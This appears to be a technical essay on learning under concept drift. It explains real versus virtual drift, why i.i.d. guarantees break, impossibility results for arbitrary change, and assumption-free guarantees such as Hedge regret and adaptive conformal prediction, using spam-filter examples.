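# Why learning under concept drift needs assumptions about how distributions change, and what those assumptions are

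## What is concept drift, and which guarantee does it break?

Concept drift is change over time in the "concept", the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. A learner, such as a spam filter or a fraud alarm, is a program that fits a predictor to past examples and applies it to new ones. Drift is common because customers change their habits, sensors wear out and fraudsters look for new tricks. The usual reason to trust a trained predictor is a theorem that assumes the data come from one unchanging distribution, so the theorem no longer applies once the distribution changes.

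A spam filter, for example, reads a message's features (words, sender, whether it contains a link) and marks the message as spam or not. The true label arrives later, perhaps because the recipient drags the message into the junk folder, and the filter can use the labelled message to update itself. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls the three steps of this loop predict, diagnose and update. *Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) points out that the labels must run at least one step behind the predictions, because otherwise nobody would need to predict them. The lag can be much longer, as when a lender forecasts bankruptcy within one year and waits a year for the label.

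P_t denotes the joint distribution of message t and its label. Drift occurs between times t and u when P_t and P_u differ.

### Change in the rule and change in the inputs

A joint distribution splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X). P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y | X), the rule, is how likely each label is for a given input. Real drift is a change in the rule, and virtual drift is a change in P(X). Spammers cause real drift when they start using word combinations that used to mark legitimate mail, such as "Facebook support" (an example from Gama and colleagues), because the same words now go with a different label. A mailbox owner who subscribes to a dozen newsletters causes virtual drift, provided that each kind of message is as likely to be spam as before.

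Both factors can change at once. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, call a change "pure" when only one factor changes. A single input, whether the message contains a link, is enough to show each pure case. The filter in this example flags every message with a link.

| | P(link) | P(spam, given link) | P(spam, given no link) | Error of the filter | Best possible filter |
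|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 | flag links (0.15) |
| Virtual drift only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.19 | flag links (0.19) |
| Real drift only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.40 | flag nothing (0.20) |

When links become more common, the filter's error rises from 15 to 19 per cent because messages with links are harder to classify, but no other filter would do better. When the rule changes, the error rises to 40 per cent, and a filter that flags nothing would have an error of only 20 per cent.

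The two cases call for different repairs. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, recommends retraining after real drift; after virtual drift the better course is to reweight the data or collect more, since retraining wastes labels and can spoil the calibration of the model's probabilities. How safely one can leave a model alone under virtual drift depends on the model, though. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, proved that virtual drift by itself never forces a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier to throw out old data, but that it can force a linear regression to do so. (The best straight line through a curve depends on which stretch of the curve the inputs come from.)

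Older papers use these terms in different ways. Gama and colleagues list several past meanings of "virtual drift", including an incomplete sample of a world that has not changed. Read and Žliobaitė define real drift as change in P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs within each label, which can change even when P(Y | X) does not. In the second row of the table, for example, the share of spam that contains a link rises from 89 to 99 per cent, but the rule stays the same.

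Drift also varies in timing. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at a single moment, as when a new spam campaign starts overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions alternate for a while, with the new one appearing more and more often until it replaces the old. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as when the same parcel-delivery scams reappear every December. Many authors separately define incremental drift, in which the distribution passes through many intermediate stages, as when a sensor slowly loses accuracy.

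### Where the term comes from, and a dispute over it

The term dates back to at least 1986, when Schlimmer and Granger used it in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*. The paper presented STAGGER, a program that learned from examples one at a time and had to determine after each failed prediction whether the error came from noise or from a concept starting to drift. In a companion paper, *Beyond incremental processing* (1986), they tested STAGGER on a concept whose definition changed twice, from red and squarish objects to small or circular ones, and then to blue or green ones. Accuracy fell right after each change and recovered once the program had learned the new definition.

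Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, traced drift to circumstances the learner cannot observe. Rules for predicting the weather differ by season, so they appear to change to a learner that cannot observe the season. Their programs kept a window of recent, trusted examples and stored old descriptions in case an earlier context returned. David Helmbold and Philip Long, in work from 1991 and 1994 that Widmer and Kubat summarise, measured drift as the probability that two successive rules disagree on a random input, and asked how large it could be while a learner could still keep its error low. Kuh and colleagues limited how often the rule could change instead of how far.

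Researchers have since disagreed about whether seasonal change counts as drift. Schlimmer and Granger illustrate drift with a fox that must revise its idea of prey as the rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and loses the brown in winter. Read and Žliobaitė's definition would exclude a regular cycle like this, because they reserve "drift" for *unforeseeable* change in the process that generates the data. If every summer is hotter than the winter before it, that pattern is part of the concept itself under their definition.

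In *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019) define drift without regard to whether the change is predictable. They attach a time stamp T to each example and treat T as a random variable. They proved that, under mild technical conditions, the distribution drifts exactly when the data and T are statistically dependent. If the words "tax return" are more common in April's mail than in October's, the mail drifts, even if the pattern repeats every year. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023)
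explain the practical motive in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*. A definition that compares distributions only at the sampled moments depends on the sampling schedule, so someone who collects mail only on Mondays could find no drift even if weekend mail is quite different. The approach assumes independent observations, and *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) addresses the harder case of dependent ones.

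Researchers mostly use "concept drift" in the broad sense. Webb and colleagues call the four seasons a good example of cyclical drift. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) adopts Read and Žliobaitė's account of what a stream is, but still classifies weekends as recurring drift.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the date is one of the inputs. If a filter uses the date, a yearly pattern is part of one fixed rule, P(Y | X, date), and only the inputs change. Without the date, the same pattern can look like a change in the rule. So whether a change is foreseeable depends on what the learner knows, whereas dependence on time is a property of the process. The broad sense is more useful for studying guarantees, because a seasonal stream violates the premise of a single distribution whether or not anyone foresaw the change. Expecting the pattern to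 repeat every year is also an assumption about change, and a method can exploit it.

### The guarantee for independent data

The risk of a classifier h at time t, written R_t(h), is the probability that h mislabels an example from P_t. Suppose first that there is no drift, so P_t is the same distribution P and the risk is the same R(h) at every time, and that the n past examples are independent draws from P. The learner cannot compute R(h), but it can compute the training error, which is the fraction of the n examples that h gets wrong. If h was chosen before seeing the examples, it gets each one wrong independently with probability R(h), so the training error typically differs from R(h) by at most about 1/√n.

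A learner does not choose in advance, however. It picks the classifier that did best on those very examples, and the winner of such a contest has usually had some luck. A useful guarantee therefore has to hold for every classifier in the class at once, and the price of that is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Filters that flag any message whose spam score exceeds some threshold have d = 1: of two messages with different scores, no threshold flags the lower and passes the higher. A linear filter over 99 word counts has d = 100. The classical theorem, which goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is that with high probability

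|R(h) − training error of h| ≤ C · √(d/n), for every h in the class,

where C is a constant that grows slowly with the confidence one demands. With d = 100, the square root is 0.1 for ten thousand examples and 0.01 for a million.

The theorem applies in the agnostic setting, where no classifier in the class needs to be good. In the table above, for example, the best filter still errs on 15 per cent of messages. In the realisable setting, some classifier in the class is always right, as would happen if every spam message contained a link and no legitimate message did. A learner that fits its data perfectly then has a risk of about d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, which is better than the theorem guarantees.

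### The step that fails

Now let the distribution move while the draws stay independent. The training error of a fixed h is still an average of n coin tosses, but the coins differ: toss i comes up "wrong" with probability R_i(h). The average settles near

(1/n) · (R_1(h) + … + R_n(h)),

which is the mean of the past risks. That part of the argument survives. The next part does not, because it puts the risk on the coming example, R_{n+1}(h), in place of this mean. Under a single distribution the two are the same number, and under drift nothing connects them.

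Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 2 per cent of messages before spammers change tactics and 30 per cent afterwards. With 900 examples from before the change and 100 from after it, the expected training error is 4.8 per cent, while the current risk is 30 per cent. Adding older examples makes the estimate worse. With 9,900 old examples and the same 100 new ones, the expected training error falls to about 2.3 per cent, and the formula gives it a narrower error bar.

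One can patch the argument with an extra term. In the 2022 paper on decision boundaries, Hinder and colleagues give the form that most theoretical work on drift relies on:

risk now ≤ average past risk + the largest gap, over all classifiers in the class, between risk now and average past risk.

We can estimate the first term on the right from past data, but not the second, because it involves the distribution of a message that has not yet arrived. A bound on the second term therefore has to come from an assumption.

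A common choice is to bound the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. "The filter is wrong" is an event, so no classifier's risk can change by more than this distance. The distance between the first and third rows of the table is 0.25, and the filter's error rises by the full 0.25. The distance between the first and second rows is larger, 0.40, yet the error rises by only 0.04. The gap term in the inequality is misleading in the same way. Over the four possible filters on this input, it is 0.28 for the virtual drift and 0.25 for the real drift, though only the real drift makes the filter obsolete. Hinder and colleagues themselves point out that the term covers the worst outcome and can be large when the decision boundary has not moved.

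Drift removes the "identically distributed" half of the usual premise. Whether it also removes independence depends on how one models the drift. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) argues that it does, because when the time of the change is unknown, each recent error is evidence about which concept currently applies, and hence about the next example. But if one treats the sequence of distributions as fixed, though unknown, the draws from it can still be independent, as the calculation above assumes. Real streams often lack this independence. Read and Žliobaitė note that successive examples can depend on one another even while the concept stays the same.

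### Other ways to score a learner

Because training error is no longer a reliable guide, researchers studying drift use other measures, such as prequential error, which is calculated by predicting each example before using its label for training. A filter that mislabels 14 of its first 200 messages has a prequential error of 7 per cent. This measures past performance fairly, since the filter is never tested on a message it has already trained on, but the running average still combines last year's mistakes with this week's. Gama and colleagues describe variants that average only over a recent window or give older mistakes less weight.

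Regret is defined without reference to a distribution. It is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight, so a learner that makes 120 mistakes when the best fixed predictor makes 90 has a regret of 30. Under drift, a learner can have low regret and still predict badly. Suppose the second half of a stream of 1,000 messages repeats the first half with every label reversed. Each fixed predictor then makes exactly 500 mistakes, so a learner that also makes 500 has zero regret.

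Regret bounds usually allow for an adversary, meaning a worst-case source of data. An oblivious adversary fixes its choices in advance, like a spammer who writes the whole year's messages in January. An adaptive adversary reacts to the learner, like a spammer who tries each message on the filter and rewrites it until it passes. Spammers are close to literal adversaries. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* describes them as active opponents whose new methods change the definition of the class. Theorists can limit an adversary in many ways, but they have to limit it somehow because, as Widmer and Kubat observe, no learner can track a rule that may change in any way at all.

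## Why is prediction impossible if the distribution can change in any way?

If a rule can change in any way, the same past data can be followed by opposite outcomes, and no learner can predict both correctly. The proof takes only a few lines, and stronger versions cover much more constrained data sources, including one that never changes the rule and one that changes it by only 1 per cent per round.

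### Two futures with the same past

Suppose that a spam filter has seen n labelled messages and now has to label message n + 1. In one possible future, the labelling rule stays the same. In the other, every label from message n + 1 onwards flips between spam and legitimate. The filter has seen the same data in both futures, including the features of the new message, so it makes the same prediction or, if it predicts at random, flags the message with the same probability. If it errs with probability p in one future, it errs with probability 1 − p in the other, so in at least one of them it errs with probability at least one half.

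This is true for any n, with or without noise, so a billion past messages help no more than ten. In the earlier example with links, the filter that flags every link has an error of 15 per cent under the original rule and 85 per cent under the flipped one. A filter that flags nothing has errors of 45 and 55 per cent. Anyone who prefers the first filter is assuming that the rule will stay the same, and we cannot tell from past messages whether it will.

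Predicting a range instead of a single value does not avoid the problem. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves a similar result for prediction sets, which are ranges meant to contain the next value (of electricity demand, say) with a chosen probability such as 90 per cent. For any process that generates data and any method that gives a bounded range at some time t, there is a second process that has the same history up to t, including the input at t, but produces a value outside the range with probability as close to 1 as one likes. This second process exists because the range is set before the value arrives, and a value far enough away will fall outside any bounded range. Only the whole number line is safe at every step, and it gives no information about the next value.

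Declining to answer is a spam filter's equivalent of predicting the whole number line. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies systems that learn by copying an expert, concludes that any guarantee under arbitrary change requires either assuming some structure or letting the learner abstain. The two-futures argument also applies to learners that train on one distribution and then must work on another. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) constructs two possible target distributions and proves that the learner has a large error on at least one of them.

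A single flip does limited damage, because the labels that arrive afterwards reveal it, and a filter that detects it can reverse its predictions. Fang makes a similar point about averages. A single failure at time t raises the average miss rate up to t by at most 1/t, so a method can keep its average under control even though any single range can miss. The source therefore has to keep changing to keep the error rate high.

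### A new rule every round

Suppose the source tosses a fair coin before each message. If the coin shows heads, messages with a link are spam and all others are legitimate. If it shows tails, the labels are reversed. The filter's input includes the message and the whole past, but not the result of the current toss. Given any message and any past, the label is equally likely to be spam or legitimate. Every prediction is therefore wrong with probability one half, and the expected number of mistakes in T rounds is T/2.

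The learner fails even though each round has a perfect rule, which the learner knows is one of two. Neither noise nor a complicated class explains this failure, because the setting is realisable and the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

The source does not need a real coin to cause this many mistakes. T/2 is an average over all 2^T possible sequences of tosses, so for any given learner, at least one fixed sequence leads to at least T/2 expected mistakes. An oblivious adversary who knows the learner's program could write down that sequence before the first message.

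Over 1,000 rounds, the filter makes 500 mistakes on average. The better of the two fixed filters, chosen in hindsight, makes about 487 on average, because one side of the coin usually comes up slightly more often. The regret is the difference, only about 13, which is why it can be possible to guarantee low regret even when it is impossible to guarantee low error.

Prediction is still possible under rapid change if the change follows a pattern. In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) consider a source whose label is 1 with probability 0.2 in odd rounds and 0.8 in even rounds. The distribution changes every round, and a predictor that ignores the time is right only half the time. A learner that keeps separate predictors for odd and even rounds approaches an error of 20 per cent, the lowest possible. By contrast, no learner can predict the coin tosses, because the past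 contains no information about the next toss.

### A fixed rule with hostile inputs

Now suppose the rule never changes. A message is spam exactly when its spam score, a number between 0 and 1, is at or above a fixed threshold unknown to the learner. If the scores were independent draws from one distribution, the learner could estimate the threshold well enough for a good filter from a few hundred examples. Suppose instead that an adversary picks the scores. Each round, it shows the learner a message whose score is the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie, waits for the prediction, and gives the message the opposite label to the one predicted.

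| Round | Score | Prediction | True label | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | spam | legitimate | above 0.5, up to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | legitimate | spam | above 0.5, up to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | spam | legitimate | above 0.625, up to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | spam | legitimate | above 0.6875, up to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.71875 | legitimate | spam | above 0.6875, up to 0.71875 |

The learner makes five mistakes in five rounds, while a filter with its threshold at 0.7 labels all five messages correctly. Any other five predictions would also have been wrong, though the scores and the final threshold would have been different. After T rounds, the thresholds consistent with the labels so far still fill an interval of width 1/2^T, so the adversary can always force another mistake, and the learner makes T mistakes in T rounds.

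This is pure virtual drift, and each round's distribution puts all its probability on a single score. So keeping the rule fixed is not enough to make prediction possible.

The adversary does not have to leave the threshold open until the end. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can run a copy of the program beforehand to work out its predictions, then fix the threshold and the list of scores before the first round. If the learner randomises, the adversary can choose each label by a coin toss and continue in the matching half of the interval, and the learner then makes T/2 mistakes on average.

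*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) turned this game into a measure of how hard a class is to learn. The adversary's plan is a binary tree. The root holds the first input, its two branches are the two possible labels, and each branch leads to the next input. The tree is valid if, for every path from top to bottom, some classifier in the class gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete valid tree. With such a tree of depth k, an adversary forces k mistakes by always taking the branch that the learner did not predict.

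Littlestone also proved that, for finite classes, a deterministic learner can guarantee at most this many mistakes. The learner keeps a list of all classifiers that agree with the labels so far. When a new input arrives, it divides the list according to the label each classifier gives, and predicts the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension. If the whole list has dimension k, the two parts cannot both have dimension k, because joining their trees under the new input would then give a tree of depth k + 1. The part with the smaller dimension, which remains after a mistake, therefore has dimension at most k − 1. Each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, so the learner makes at most k mistakes. For learners that randomise, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that the best achievable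 expected number of mistakes equals a randomised version of the dimension.

Thresholds have a VC dimension of only 1, because no threshold flags the lower of two scores and passes the higher. A tree can avoid that combination because its next input, unlike those in a fixed set, can depend on the labels so far. If 0.5 is legitimate, the next score is 0.75, and if 0.5 is spam, the next score is 0.25, so either label is possible again. Every path is consistent with some threshold because the last score labelled spam on the path can serve as the threshold, as *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) notes in its short proof. (If the path contains no spam, a threshold of 1 works.) The tree can go on for ever, so thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension.

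The adversary can force infinitely many mistakes only if there are infinitely many possible scores. With c distinct thresholds on a finite grid, it can force exactly log₂ c mistakes, rounded down, which is 6 for a hundred thresholds and 19 for a million. If a computer stores the score in 32 bits, the adversary can force at most 32. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) extends the known result for thresholds to more complicated rules. For filters that flag scores between two cut-offs, Daga and Ramu found that doubling the size of the grid adds exactly two mistakes, except on the smallest grids.

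Even with infinitely many possible thresholds, a learner may do well in the long run. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, point out that if the classifiers can be arranged in a list, some learner's error rate tends to zero even on adversarial inputs. Suppose the threshold has finitely many decimals. The learner can list all such numbers and always use the first one that no label has contradicted. Each mistake eliminates at least one entry, so if the true threshold is Nth in the list, the learner makes at most N − 1 mistakes. But the adversary can make N as large as it likes, so no one can bound the number of mistakes in advance.

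*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) restates the general result that a class is learnable from fully adversarial data, with sublinear regret, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The paper calls classes with finite dimension "somewhat contrived". One example is the class of filters that block at most k senders out of an unlimited number. A learner that trusts every sender until their first spam message makes one mistake per blocked sender, so at most k mistakes in total. Linear filters, which include thresholds, have infinite dimension, but they become learnable under suitable limits on the inputs.

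### A rule that moves a little each round

In the settings so far, either the rule or the inputs could be chosen freely. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) restricts both. The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The rule always belongs to a known class and determines the labels without noise. It may change between rounds, but the rules of rounds t − 1 and t disagree on a random input with probability at most Δ_t. The whole sequence of rules is also fixed before the first input arrives.

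Their theorem concerns points spread evenly around a circle. The rule is a line through the centre, with label 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Some learner can guarantee that its expected number of mistakes grows more slowly than T for every permitted sequence of lines if and only if the sum Δ_1 + … + Δ_T also grows more slowly than T.

An example shows why the condition is necessary. Two lines at an angle α to each other label the points differently on two opposite arcs, which together make up a fraction α/π of the circle. Turning a line by πΔ therefore changes the labels of exactly a fraction Δ of the points. In the example, the source turns the line by πΔ each round, clockwise or anticlockwise according to a fair coin toss, where Δ is at most one half.

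Suppose the learner even knows exactly where the line was in the previous round. The new line is in one of two positions, 2πΔ apart, and these disagree on a fraction 2Δ of the points. On those points the label depends on a coin the learner has not seen, so any prediction is wrong with probability one half. The probability of a mistake is at least ½ · 2Δ = Δ. (The printed proof draws 0 or 1 where it needs a random sign. With 0 or 1 the line either stays or turns, and the same reasoning gives only Δ/2.)

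If no Δ_t exceeds one half, the expected number of mistakes is at least Δ_1 + … + Δ_T. When a Δ_t does exceed one half, Hanneke and colleagues turn the line by only 90 degrees, which already forces an error of one half, as in the coin-flip argument. So if the sum of the drift rates grows in proportion to T, the number of mistakes does too. This bound is an average over random turns, but they use Fatou's lemma, a standard result on limits, to show that for at least one fixed sequence of lines, the learner's mistakes also grow in proportion to T in the long run.

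A drift rate of Δ = 0.01 corresponds to a turn of 1.8 degrees per round. Every learner then has an expected error of at least 1 per cent in every round, or at least 10,000 expected mistakes in a million rounds. If the line stood still, the error would fall roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data. When the line keeps turning, more data cannot remove the last 1 per cent, because it comes from a turn that happens after the data were collected. If the drift slows down so that Δ_t = 1/t, the drift rates sum to only about 14 over a million rounds, and the theorem allows an error rate that tends to zero.

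The condition is also sufficient, and this half of the theorem holds for any class with finite VC dimension d and any fixed distribution of inputs. If a learner trains only on the last M examples, its expected error is, up to a constant, at most the total drift during those M rounds plus a term of about d · log(M/d)/M for having only M examples. Each round's drift counts in at most M windows, so over T rounds the drift term averages at most M · (Δ_1 + … + Δ_T)/T, which tends to zero for any fixed M if the sum grows more slowly than T. A large enough M makes the remaining term as small as desired.

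When drift is slow and steady, it is harder to determine how far the best achievable error lies above Δ, and researchers are still studying drifting lines. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) covers the case where some of the labels are also wrong.

Hanneke and colleagues say that the necessary half extends to lines in higher dimensions and to rectangles, but it does not extend to every class. For example, the two rules from the coin-flip argument, "links are spam" and "everything else is spam", disagree on every message, so a cap of Δ = 0.01 rules out switching between them. The learner then needs only one label to find the right rule, even though the caps still add up to 0.01 · T. A drift rate is harmful only if the class contains rules close enough together for the source to switch between them at that rate.

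### What the arguments leave open

These are all worst-case arguments. They prove that a bad sequence exists for each learner, but they don't show how often such sequences occur. Spammers adapt their messages to the filter, but a sensor wears out regardless of what the learner predicts. Blanchard and colleagues treat independent data and adversarial data as two extremes and place typical real applications between them.

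The arguments also concern the absolute number of mistakes, not regret relative to a fixed predictor. The binary search is the only clear case where a fixed predictor does much better than the learner. A fixed predictor does hardly better than the learner on the coin flips, and it can do far worse on a long stream with a turning line, because the line eventually points in a very different direction.

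How far ahead the learner has to predict also matters. De Silva and colleagues describe another source, which repeats its last label with probability 0.1 and switches to the other label with probability 0.9. A learner that must commit today to predictions for the whole future cannot beat chance, because the influence of today's label dies out and both labels are equally common in the long run. But if it predicts one round at a time, it can always predict a switch and be right 90 per cent of the time.

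### Hume and the no-free-lunch theorems

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nothing justifies reasoning from the past to the future. Logic cannot justify it, because we can suppose without contradiction that tomorrow will be different. Nor can experience, since *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that trusting induction because it has worked before is itself an induction, which makes the argument circular. The two-futures argument is a version of Hume's point about logic, because both futures are consistent with everything that has happened.

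In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) draw the same parallel for theorems that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. In their smallest example, someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 methods of predicting each morning from the earlier ones. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three others, and three errors in the remaining one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is therefore wrong half the time on average, as in the coin-flip argument with T = 3.

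The usual no-free-lunch theorem for classifiers assumes a fixed labelling rule and covers only inputs that are missing from the training data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that every learner's accuracy on those inputs is exactly 50 per cent on average over all possible labellings. The theorem leaves out inputs in the training data because their labels are already known. Under unrestricted drift, however, those labels can change in any way. The filter that looks only for links has been trained on thousands of examples of each of its two possible inputs, but the old labels give no information about the next one.

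A common objection to such theorems is that they average over worlds nobody expects. If every labelling is equally likely, the labels one has seen carry no information about the others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that treating all labellings as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they see no reason to accept that assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that if simpler labellings get more weight, some learners do better than others on average.

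The reply is convincing about averages. Few real streams draw a new rule by coin toss every round, so an expected error of one half is a poor forecast for most of them. But the reply does not affect the worst-case claims, where the coin is used only to prove that a bad sequence exists. Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves defend a weaker theorem of this kind: every method that uses only data fails in some situation where another method succeeds. In the two-futures argument, the other method happens to reverse its predictions at the right moment.

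Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond by giving up the search for one assumption that would justify all learning. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, they argue that Hume confused the claim that every induction needs some assumption with the claim that every induction needs the same one, such as "nature is uniform". The second claim does not follow from the first. A learning method can take a local assumption, such as "this rule moves by at most 1 per cent per round", as an input alongside the data, and one can then prove that the method performs well if the assumption is true. They accept that the local assumption also needs support, and that the demand for support may never end. Under drift, the evidence for a cap on future change is the change observed so far, and a rule that has moved by less than 1 per cent per round for ten years can still flip tomorrow.

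## What can be guaranteed with no assumption about change?

Without an assumption about change, nobody can bound the probability that the next prediction is wrong. Some guarantees still hold on every sequence. They bound a learner's total error relative to a comparator, or fix an error rate averaged over many rounds, and they exist for voting over a list of predictors, for prediction sets and for probability forecasts. However, a learner can satisfy any of these guarantees and still predict badly.

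### Almost as good as the best fixed predictor

Suppose a mailbox owner has N ready-made spam filters and does not know which to trust. The Hedge algorithm, due to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, starts by giving every filter a weight of 1. For each message it picks one filter at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that filter's answer. When the true label arrives, it multiplies the weight of every filter that was wrong by e^(−η), where the learning rate η is a small positive number. (If losses can be anything between 0 and 1, the factor is e^(−η · loss), as in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019).)

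Let L be Hedge's expected number of mistakes in T rounds and L* the number made by the best single filter in hindsight. With η = √(8 ln N / T), as *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) reports,

L − L* ≤ √((T/2) · ln N).

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. If Hedge errs with probability p in a round, Hoeffding's lemma shows that the total falls to at most e^(−ηp + η²/8) times its previous value. After T rounds the total is therefore at most N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8). It is also at least the best filter's weight, e^(−ηL*). Taking logarithms gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8, and the chosen η makes the two terms on the right equal.

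This argument doesn't depend on where the labels come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them, provided that the adversary cannot foresee Hedge's random choices. Without that condition, the bound can fail. If the list contains only "flag everything" and "flag nothing", an adversary who can predict the learner's answers can make the learner wrong in all T rounds, while one of the two filters is wrong in at most T/2.

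With 100 filters and 10,000 messages, each mistake reduces a filter's weight by about 6 per cent, and Hedge makes at most about 152 more mistakes than the best filter, or 1.5 per cent of the messages. A million filters would raise this bound only to 263. With infinitely many filters, there may be no such guarantee. Thresholds, for example, have none because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

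No algorithm can improve on the rate √(T ln N) in the worst case, according to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018). The rate is no better for independent data. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, points out that the regret per round matches the sampling error a learner would face if every example came from one fixed distribution. This is compatible with the impossibility results because change also makes the comparator less accurate. If the best fixed filter is wrong half the time, Hedge may be wrong 51.5 per cent of the time without violating its bound.

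It can also do much worse than that for long stretches. Suppose there are two filters and 10,000 messages. Filter A is right on the first 5,000 and wrong on the rest, and filter B is the reverse. Hedge makes about 30 mistakes in the first half, while it learns to trust A. By then A's weight is so far ahead that B needs the whole second half to catch up, and Hedge gets about 4,970 of those 5,000 messages wrong. Its regret at the end is half a mistake, because each filter also made 5,000. (A comparator that may switch from A to B would reveal the failure, but bounds against such comparators depend on how often they switch.)

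Hedge's absolute error bound is the best filter's error rate plus the 1.5 per cent. The 1.5 per cent requires no assumption about change, but the best filter's error rate is low only if one fixed predictor stays good over the entire stream, which is an assumption about change.

### The right miss rate on average

Prediction sets, which miss when the true value falls outside them, have a different kind of guarantee. Conformal prediction builds such sets from the past errors of any forecasting model. Each past day gets a score, such as the distance between forecast and actual electricity demand. For a target miss rate α of 10 per cent, the method finds a number q that is at least as large as 90 per cent of the past scores. The set then contains every value within q of the new forecast. If q is 40 megawatts and the forecast is 900, the set runs from 860 to 940.

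When the days are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones, so the set misses about 10 per cent of the time. Drift removes this guarantee. For example, if a heatwave makes the forecasts worse, the old scores are too small and the sets miss too often.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed to correct the level instead of modelling the drift. Their method replaces α by a working level α_t and updates it after every round:

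α_{t+1} = α_t + γ · (α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With γ = 0.005 and α = 0.1, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. When the level is below 0, the set contains every possible value. When it is above 1, the set is empty.

These two extremes keep the level between −γ and 1 + γ. Each step is smaller than γ, and once the level is below 0 the set cannot miss, so the level has to rise again. Likewise, an empty set always misses, so a level above 1 has to fall. Now add up the updates for rounds 1 to T. The intermediate levels cancel, leaving

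α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ · (αT − number of misses),

and dividing by γT gives

miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the miss rate differs from the target α by at most (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT). With a step γ of 0.005, 10,000 rounds, and a target and starting level of 0.1, this is 0.905/50, or about 0.018. The bound on excess misses is tighter. The level can fall only from 0.1 to −0.005, so the miss rate can exceed the target by at most 0.0021. The miss rate must therefore be between 8.2 and 10.2 per cent.

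Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, refitting the model each day to the last 1,250 trading days. They measured coverage (the share of sets that contain the true value) over two-year windows. A version with a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed near the 90 per cent target, varying no more than it would if misses were independent.

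That is good evidence about stocks, but the theorem allows much worse results. Suppose an adversary places the true value outside the set whenever the set is bounded. Starting from a level of 0.1, the method misses the first 23 values in a row before its level drops below 0 and it produces an unbounded set, which contains every possible value. Since the miss rate must approach 10 per cent, about 90 per cent of the sets must be unbounded.

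### Sets that contain everything or nothing

A method can meet the coverage target without a forecasting model or any data. It outputs the set of all values for nine rounds and the empty set in the tenth, then repeats. After every tenth round, its coverage is exactly 90 per cent on any sequence. Principato and Stoltz (2025) use this kind of alternation in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* to show that the coverage target is always attainable. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) call coverage alone a "meaningless metric" in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*.

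The problem also occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues used ten years of American Express share prices to test a successor of adaptive conformal inference that tunes its own step size. Its prediction sets covered 95.6 per cent of the values, against a target of 95 per cent, but at least a tenth of the sets were infinite. Their own method, which uses a betting scheme to set the width, produced no infinite sets but covered slightly too few values, at 93.2 per cent.

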